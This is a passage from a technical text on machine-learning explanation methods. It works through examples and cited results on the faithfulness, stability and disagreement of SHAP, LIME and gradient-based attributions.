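The nurse who wants to know what will happen if the fever comes down can find out without an attribution. She can run the sickness model again on a patient with a cough and no fever and read off the 5. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it.

One extra run is enough only if the user has a single change in mind. To find out whether any change within some range would affect the output, they analyse a simple test that draws n random points from the range and runs the model on each. If the output moves at any of them, the model is sensitive. The test never raises a false alarm, but it can miss a sensitive region that none of the points happens to hit. By their formula, the probability of a miss is

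[1 − (2ε/Lδ)ᵖ]ⁿ

where p is the number of features that change together, δ is how far they can move, ε is the smallest change in output that counts, and L is a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels. The user wants to detect a 1% change in output when the pixels change by up to 5%, and L is 1. A random point then has a 0.4¹⁰ chance, or about one in 10,000, of landing in the sensitive region. Finding the region with 90% probability takes about 22,000 runs, which they give as roughly 20,000. This assumes that the region lies well inside the range. If it sits in a corner, it can be about 1,000 times smaller, and the number of runs rises in proportion.

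For a single feature, the same calculation gives five runs, or eleven if the sensitive region is at the end of the range. Checking 20 features one at a time would therefore take at most 220 runs, while permutation sampling with 1,000 orders needs about 19,000. When features change together, the number of runs needed for direct querying grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other method based only on queries can do much better in the worst case.

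The impossibility theorem still holds for models with a limit on steepness, so that limit does not explain why querying succeeds where SHAP fails. One practical advantage of an attribution is that it covers every feature without requiring the user to think of a question. The user can choose which features to query from the attribution, such as a "patient ID" ranked near the top, and can then use the queries to establish what those features do.

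### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns features that vary continuously. Another line of criticism starts with models whose features and outputs are all yes or no, where logic can determine which features a prediction depends on. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

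*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, presents a model with four features in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. The model is like an alarm connected to three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) if the power is on and exactly one sensor has failed.

| Working sensors | Number of combinations | Output with power on | Output with power off |
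|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the power is on and all three sensors work, the output is 0. The three working sensors guarantee this output whether or not the power is on. A set that omits any sensor is not sufficient, because the alarm would go off if that sensor failed while the power was on. The three sensors are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and the power is irrelevant.

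To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 combinations as equally likely and let v(S) be the average output over the combinations that match the input on S. The effect of learning that the power is on depends only on how many sensors are already known to work:

| Sensors known to work | Average output, power unknown | Average output, power on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
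| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives the four rows equal weight, so the power's score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about +0.17. The scores must sum to −3/16, the output minus the average output, which leaves about −0.12 for each sensor. Ranking features by the size of their scores would put the power first, even though switching it off would change nothing and a fault in any sensor would set off the alarm.

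The construction works for four or more features. To see how often such cases arise, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, but in only 1,664 of about a million function-input pairs. These rates might be quite different for trained models, which are not a random sample of all possible functions.

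The power's score of +0.17 can be defended, because someone who knew nothing about the sensors should expect the alarm to sound more often when the power is on. Marques-Silva and Huang considered a similar defence, that the power's positive sign sets it apart from the sensors, but rejected it because the power plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it. That is a good objection to using the score to explain this prediction. But the score also depends heavily on the assumption that the power is off half the time. If the power were on 99% of the time, its score would fall to about 0.003 and each sensor's would be about −0.125, which is a sensible ranking.

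A nonzero exact interventional score proves that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, because a feature the model never uses always scores 0. The alarm, for example, does depend on the power. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a model has access to something it should not use. However, a score of 0 does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

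Relevance also has other reasonable definitions, and a score that is wrong under one may be right under another. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives an example in which the output equals x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. When all three features are 1, the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva count this as an error because x1 and x2 together form a minimal sufficient set. But changing x1 alone leaves the output at 1, so someone who measures a feature's effect by changing only that feature would consider the 0 correct.

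SHAP's scores are harder to defend in other examples. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a model with two continuous features, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. The output is x1 if x1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it is x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 0.5, and x2 − 2 if it is not. In the input being explained, both features are 1. The output therefore equals x1 and does not depend on x2, as long as x1 stays at or above 0.5. The value of v is 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only x1 known, 1.5 with only x2 known and 1 with both known, so SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 0.5.

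### Repairs to the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the failures to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. The value function averages the model's output over inputs that may have little to do with the prediction. The paper proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the set of features S is sufficient for the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orderings in which adding it makes the features included so far sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power in the same way in 1954, by counting how often adding a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

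For the alarm, this gives each sensor a score of 1/3 and the power a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's new score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, which rules out all the Boolean failures described above.

The new scores contain less information in other respects, because they are never negative and do not show the size or direction of a feature's effect. For the sickness patient, only the fever and the cough together guarantee an output of 2, so each gets ½. The nurse would learn that the output of 2 depends on both symptoms, but still would not learn that it will rise to 5 if the fever comes down.

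When the output is a number, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. In one of Létoffé and colleagues' examples, the output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. Both features are 1 for the input, and ordinary SHAP scores them 0 and 0.25. If the analyst ignores changes of up to 0.4, the new scores are 1 and 0. If she ignores changes of up to 0.6, knowing x2 alone is also enough to determine the prediction, and both scores become 0.5.

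The new scores are also harder to compute, because showing that a set is sufficient means ruling out every exception. Létoffé and colleagues proved that exact calculation is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted this difficulty in 2023. Any score that is 0 only for irrelevant features could be used to identify the relevant ones, which is already a hard problem for these circuits.

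An alternative from Létoffé and colleagues needs less computation. It keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one for the original input and 0 if it differs. They tested it on 112 inputs to six small decision trees, each with more than two possible outputs. The ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error in general. For the alarm, it only reverses the sign of every score, so the power still has the score with the largest magnitude.

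Marques-Silva and colleagues (2025) estimate the sufficiency-based scores from a sample of inputs with a method called nuSHAP. It treats a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input that matches on those features has a different prediction. This is fast and works on any model, but a set can pass the test simply because the sample contains no exception. They ran nuSHAP and the SHAP software on the same samples from ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings among the top features. This shows that one ranking cannot replace the other, but not which is more faithful, because SHAP measures changes in the average output and nuSHAP measures what is needed to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues nevertheless take the result as further evidence that SHAP is flawed.

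## How much explanations change with sampling, retraining and choice of method

Scores can change when the analyst switches methods, for example from SHAP to nuSHAP. They can also change under a single method if it samples at random, the input differs slightly, or someone retrains the model.

Whether a change in scores counts against faithfulness depends on what else changed. If the scores differ when the model, input and method are the same, at least one set of scores is wrong, and a reader with only one set can't tell whether that set is wrong. If the model has changed, the scores should change whenever the new model works differently. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues call this requirement "model relativism" in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026). A method that gave every feature a score of 1 for every model would be perfectly stable but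 would fail this requirement.

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME draws new perturbations each time it runs, so two explanations of one prediction can differ. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest on data with eight features and six regions, where a different set of three features determined the label in each region. They then ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region and recorded which three features it selected. The selected features varied from run to run.

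There was also an error that repetition would not reveal. In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions from one another, not the ones that determined the label inside them. When Zhang and colleagues drew the perturbations ten times closer to the input in one of these regions, LIME found the right three. More samples at the original distance would only have made the wrong answer more consistent. (The "right" features here come from the process that generated the data, and the forest may have learned something slightly different.)

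In other cases LIME's explanations hardly varied. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate Compas risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. It consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They considered the explanations trustworthy because these features were the same across runs and for both defendants. Low variation does rule out sampling noise as a problem, but it isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy, because a method with a systematic error repeats it every time.

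SHAP has sampling noise too, unless the software calculates the scores exactly. Suppose an analyst estimates the scores for the sickness patient from 16 random orders of the two symptoms. Each order gives the fever either +5 or −3, so the estimate varies around the true score of +1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 10% of runs give the fever a negative score. With 100 orders, fewer than 1% of runs do.

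More sampling does not improve the ranking in the same way. The two symptoms have equal true scores, but one or the other ranks higher in 80% of runs with 16 sampled orders and in 92% with 100. The gap between their estimated scores shrinks with more sampling, but an exact tie becomes less likely, so a reader who looks only at the ranking is no better off.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated SHAP explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Each run used 100 background rows, a number common in the software's tutorials. The explanations varied substantially even when the model was confident, as in one adverse credit decision. With more advanced estimators, the scores varied less in size, but the feature rankings remained about as unstable as with random sampling.

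Repeating the explanation with different random seeds and reporting the spread of the scores is more useful than fixing the seed, which would make every run identical without making the scores more accurate. The repeats require only more queries to the same model.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measured instability as the largest value of

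‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of scores for the input x, and x′ is any other input within a small distance of it. A large value means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the scores.

Explanations of a simple linear classifier were stable, but those of a small neural network changed considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, a little random noise hardly affected the network's predicted probability, yet it altered the explanations from every method tested, and LIME's most of all. A network also gave probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff, but the maps of the gradient at each pixel looked very different.

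These results do not show that the explanations were wrong. A model can give two inputs the same output while responding to them differently, as in a model that outputs the larger of two features:

| Input | Output | Gradient | SHAP scores, baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | 1 and 0 | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0 and 1 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

The gradient switches completely from one feature to the other, and it is correct both times because a tiny change to the smaller feature has no effect. By Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, the gradient's instability over this pair of inputs is 100, while SHAP's is 1. SHAP is more stable here because it measures something different from the gradient, and a user could not tell from its nearly equal scores which feature to adjust.

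In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved guarantees that SHAP and several other methods give similar explanations for nearby inputs. These guarantees depend on how smooth the model is, so some of the instability that people attribute to explanations comes from the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model should see its erratic responses to background noise, whereas someone using the model to learn about the world needs the stable patterns. An explanation faithful to the model should meet the debugger's standard and show the erratic responses too.

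Sampling noise can also inflate their measure of input sensitivity. If LIME gives different scores when run twice on the same input, it will also give different scores for two nearly identical inputs, and dividing that difference by the very small distance between them produces a very large number. Using the same random draws for both inputs, or averaging many runs, would separate sampling noise from input sensitivity.

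A user can often make explanations more stable by averaging over a wider area around the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved this for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. For both, the instability measure is at most the model's largest gradient magnitude divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the perturbations. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the scores then reflect the model's average behaviour over a larger region and may miss its behaviour at the input itself.

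*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide reference scores. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three methods but came closest to the reference scores.

### What retraining changes

Training usually involves some randomness, so the same procedure can produce different models from the same data. Models that perform about equally well form a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

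Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often such models disagree about which features matter most. They ranked features by a global measure, the average absolute SHAP score over many inputs. In data on breast tumours, two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted-tree models, their flip rate, or how often their order reversed between training runs, was 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Their average scores were 0.940 and 0.901, so the two features mattered almost equally.

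Sampling noise cannot account for most of the changes between retrained networks. Across 20 neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, 87% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning their flip rate was above 10%. When one network was kept fixed and Kernel SHAP was run 20 times with different sets of 50 background rows, 11% of pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, 4% were. These scores were averaged over many patients, which cancels some of the noise, so a single patient's score would probably vary more from run to run.

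Boosting can make a model favour one of two similar features, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses perimeter, it accounts for most of what area could explain, so later trees use area less. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker et al., 2026) describes this effect and gives a simplified formula in which the favoured feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives a ratio of about 5.3, but in the paper's experiments the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree depth. The trees in a random forest do not correct one another, so the imbalance tends to disappear as the forest grows.

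Explanations can still be unstable after randomness is removed from the training procedure, because the training data can change. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models without random sampling of rows and columns, the models were identical whatever the seed. But when they trained them on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from the training procedure. A company that retrains its model every month on new data could see similar instability.

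*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations tended to agree more as the training set grew, but it describes the interaction between training randomness and agreement as not well enough understood.

### The impossibility theorem of 2026

Caraker and colleagues proved that if equally good models put two features in opposite orders, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do, *stable* if it is the same for all the equally good models, and *complete* if it ranks every pair of features without ties.

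To prove this, suppose model A gives income a higher score than debt, and model B gives debt a higher score than income. A complete ranking must put either income or debt first. If it puts income first, a stable ranking must do the same for model B, but a ranking that is faithful to B must put debt first, which is a contradiction. If it puts debt first, the same contradiction arises with model A.

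Caraker and colleagues call a ranking complete only if it leaves no features tied. SHAP scores are complete in a different sense, which is that they sum to the output minus the baseline output. They can do this exactly in both models and still rank income and debt in opposite orders, and they can do it when two features tie, as the fever and the cough do at +1 each. The two senses are easy to confuse because Bilodeau and colleagues' earlier theorem uses the one about sums. Caraker and colleagues summarise that theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

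The theorem nearly restates its assumption. If two models rank features differently, no single ranking can match both, whether or not any features are correlated. Correlation matters because it makes such disagreements likely. When two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher in half of the training runs, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

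Caraker and colleagues' experiments show that high correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. Two other tumour measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped ranks only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, and none was unstable. It is unclear how large a difference in importance is needed to keep a ranking stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and 0% in another.

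Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each and looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if three or more of the 20 models ordered at least one such pair differently from the majority. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

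The survey describes 68% as a conservative lower bound, since a test with 20 models would detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But the test can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of reaching the threshold, and if a data set has 20 such pairs that vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches it is 79%. The survey also counts swaps between two features near the bottom of the list, which few users would care about. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reorders some correlated features, but it does not show that the most important feature changes in 68% of data sets.

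### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), allows ties instead of ranking every feature. The analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP score in each model, and averages these scores across models. For each pair of features, she then divides the difference between their averages by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. The test is needed because two averages are almost never exactly equal. A tie means there is too little evidence across the models to order the features, which may still differ in importance.

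On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeating SHAP on resampled data for a single model left the rate at 18.8%, as expected, because repetition reduces only sampling noise and not differences between models.

For perimeter and area in the tumour data, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but this means little because Caraker and colleagues had only 50 models, and there is only one way to average all of them. Based on their formula, an estimated 120 models would be needed to reduce the rate to 5%.

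The case for averaging is strongest when the question is about the data or the training procedure. A scientist who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer should not publish a ranking that depends on a random seed. The case for averaging is much weaker when the question is about the one model that made a decision.

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender whose data included several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging the scores across models gave each applicant the same main reason every time. But the lender uses only one model to refuse an applicant. If that model relied on salary, an explanation that names salary and bonus jointly partly describes models not used in the decision.

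Averaging explanations across models can hide which features each model uses. An earlier section described one model that uses only x1 and another that uses only x2. For the input (1, 1), the first model's interventional SHAP scores were 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the second model's were 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25 for each feature, which describes neither model. Both models' conditional SHAP scores are also 0.25 for each feature.

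Caraker and colleagues describe the order of features within an interchangeable group as unreliable information that DASH rightly discards. That order is a poor guide to what the next model will do, but it may show which input the deployed model uses. They acknowledge this distinction, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This advice is sensible for explaining individual decisions too.

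The same distinction weakens their conclusion that a SHAP audit for discrimination is a coin flip when a proxy for a protected characteristic correlates with another feature. Two auditors who examine separately trained models may reach opposite conclusions, but this may be because one model relies on the proxy more than the other. If both auditors examine the deployed model and calculate the scores accurately, they will agree. Differences between equally accurate models can even be useful because, as Rawal and colleagues point out, they give a developer a choice of which to deploy.

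### Switching to another method

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations for the same model and input. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one diabetes prediction made by a neural network. SHAP gave body mass index a negative score, while LIME and integrated gradients gave it a positive one. The gradient method ranked a measure of family history first, while the other three ranked blood glucose first.

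Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicts between explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

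Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs, using enough samples to make random noise a minor factor. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. More lenient measures showed somewhat less disagreement. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

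These differences do not by themselves show that any method is unfaithful. The fever's scores of −2.86 from LIME with a narrow kernel and +1 from SHAP, for example, measure different things. In later work cited by Krishna and colleagues, Tessa Han and others showed that the methods all fit simple linear approximations to the model but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. A user therefore needs to decide what she wants to know before choosing a method.

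In practice, few people settle disagreements that way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of a Compas prediction. About half of the participants had also taken part in the interviews. When one of the two explanations came from Kernel SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition would tend to hide a model's reliance on something unexpected, such as snow in a photograph of a wolf.

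Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The sample is small, but none of the answers suggests that the profession had a standard procedure.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about an existing model, because retraining produces a different model.

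## Explanations from gradients

Several of the methods that Krishna and colleagues compared with LIME and SHAP use a model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. LIME and SHAP estimate a model's response from many runs on altered inputs, but someone who has a neural network's weights can calculate the gradient exactly, because the network is a chain of simple operations whose rates of change multiply together. This calculation, called a backward pass, starts at the output and works back to the input. It takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs and gives the rate for every feature at once, however many features the input has.

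Gradients are of little use for decision trees, whose output is flat between thresholds and therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

### Four ways to use the gradient

The simplest method scores each feature i by its component of the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the input. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger scores.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a model that adds up weighted features, this product is the amount the feature adds to the total. In other models, the products generally do not sum to the output.

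SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

(1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ε)

Each ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) judged the resulting maps by eye. They preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

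IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The scores satisfy completeness because the small changes along the line add up to the difference in output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and found that 20 to 300 points along the line were usually enough to approximate the integral. They advise users to check that the scores sum to roughly the difference in output and to add points if they do not. Sarpong and Commey note that the method reduces to gradient times input when the baseline is all zeros and the gradient is evaluated only at the input.

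The first two methods therefore take one backward pass each, SmoothGrad takes about 50, and integrated gradients takes 20 to 300. For a 100-by-100-pixel image, SHAP's permutation sampling needs about 10,000 model runs to go through one ordering of the pixels.

### Where gradients agree with LIME and SHAP

To calculate gradients for the sickness score, let the fever u and the cough v take any value from 0 to 1, and let the output be 5u + 5v − 8uv. The gradient for the fever is 5 − 8v, which is −3 for the patient with both symptoms. SmoothGrad also gives −3, because the noise in v averages out.

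For integrated gradients, we use the healthy person as the baseline. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, both symptoms equal α, so the fever's gradient is 5 − 8α. Its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is 5 − 4 = 1, so the fever's score is +1.

The −3 is also the effect of removing the fever and the score LIME approaches as its kernel narrows, and the +1 is also the SHAP score. These matches depend on the formula, however. The model 5u + 5v − 8u²v gives the same outputs for all four kinds of patient, since u² equals u when u is 0 or 1, but its gradients are different:

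| Method | Fever and cough in 5u + 5v − 8uv | Fever and cough in 5u + 5v − 8u²v |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3 and −3 | −11 and −3 |
| Removing one symptom | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 |
| Integrated gradients from the healthy person | +1 and +1 | −0.33 and +2.33 |
| SHAP with the healthy person as baseline | +1 and +1 | +1 and +1 |

In the first model, the scores fall into two groups, each containing both a gradient method and a perturbation method. The gradient, the removal of one symptom and narrow-kernel LIME all measure how the output responds to changes near this input. Integrated gradients and SHAP divide the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's among the features. Which of these a score measures usually matters more than whether the method uses queries or derivatives. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*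 (Deng, Pei et al., 2025) instead classifies methods by their formulas, which puts integrated gradients with gradient times input, and SHAP with methods that remove one feature. That classification is useful for understanding how the scores are computed, but grouping methods by what the scores measure is more useful for interpreting them.

The second model shows that the inputs a method uses matter as well as the question it answers. The model's gradient of −11 describes what would happen if the patient had slightly less than a whole fever, which never happens. If a network learns from yes-or-no symptoms, nothing in its training determines how it behaves between 0 and 1. Both gradient methods depend on that behaviour, while LIME and SHAP in this example use only the outputs for the four real cases.

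The gradient times the size of a change equals the effect of that change if the output changes linearly along the way. Integrated gradients and SHAP with the same single baseline give the same attributions if features do not interact. They also agree if the model is a sum of products of features, with each feature measured as its difference from the baseline and no feature repeated within a product, because both methods divide each product equally among its features.

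Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and SHAP disagree on a model that outputs the smaller of two features. With a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 3), the first feature is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives the second feature 0. SHAP gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The 0 correctly reflects that small changes to the second feature have no effect, but lowering that feature to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

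Integrated gradients and SHAP belong to the same mathematical family. Integrated gradients moves all features together from the baseline to the input, while SHAP moves them one at a time and averages over every order. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to both.

There is also a formal link on the local side. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same scores if they use the same bell curve and enough samples. If a is a randomly perturbed copy of the input, both scores equal

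cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

The numerator measures how closely the output varies with feature i. C-LIME simplifies LIME by giving every perturbation the same weight, not limiting the number of features in the explanation, and not dividing columns into ranges. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the standard LIME software will agree with SmoothGrad.

The same paper compares how many samples SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, and C-LIME, which only queries the model, need to reach the same explanation. The number proven sufficient grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but faster than linearly for C-LIME. One likely reason is that a backward pass returns a number for every feature, while a query returns only one number. SmoothGrad also converged faster in the paper's experiments, although both methods needed far fewer samples than the proofs suggest.

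### Flat regions

A feature can be responsible for a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

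SmoothGrad detects the feature only if some of its noisy copies of the input land on the slope. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies fall below x = 1, so the score is about 0.16. With σ = 0.2, almost none do, so the score is practically zero. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME can fail in the same way, because its perturbations may all stay in the flat region.

Removing one feature at a time can also miss saturation. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has a fever, a cough or both, and computes this as the smaller of 1 and u + v, where u and v are 1 if the patient has a fever and a cough, respectively, and 0 if not. For a patient with both symptoms, the gradients are 0, and removing either symptom alone doesn't change the output. SHAP and integrated gradients each assign ½ to both symptoms when the baseline is a healthy person. The zeros correctly describe the effect of changing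 one symptom, and are misleading only if they are taken to mean that the model ignores the symptoms.

### Noisy gradients

Gradients can also be too sensitive. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise to a photograph, but too little for a person to see. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the gradient for one pixel fluctuated sharply. Many networks are built from functions such as max(0, z), whose slope jumps at zero, so their gradients need not vary smoothly.

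For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 averages out these swings and gives 1. This predicts the effect of changing x by 0.1 much better than the plain gradient does, though the plain gradient is better for a change of 0.0001.

Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad's average as the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. This doesn't hold for some implementations, which average only the sizes of the gradients and ignore their signs.

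Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Their test measured plausibility, since a coherent map highlights what a person would expect. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might be central to the network's decision.

### Baselines, paths and words

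Integrated gradients avoids many of the problems that flat regions cause, but its scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the sickness patient is someone with only a cough, the fever gets −3 and the cough gets 0, as with SHAP.

The usual baseline for images is a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, and a black image often meets both conditions. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so any feature with the same value in both gets a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, multiplying by the input means the map can never highlight the ball.

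An alternative called expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data, much as interventional SHAP does. The scores then depend less on any one baseline, but they compare the input with an average over the data.

All smooth paths between the same two points give scores with the same total, but they may divide it differently among the features. A path that raises the fever to 1 before raising the cough gives the fever +5 and the cough −3. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. This is a fairness argument, like the symmetry requirement behind SHAP, and it does not ensure that the inputs on the line resemble real data. The line from a black image to a photograph, for example, consists of darkened copies of the photograph.

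This problem is worse for text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and the gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in those numbers. A tiny change to the embedding of "fever" does not produce the embedding of another word, so the gradient does not directly show what would happen if the writer had chosen a different word. Most points on a line between two embeddings do not correspond to any word either.

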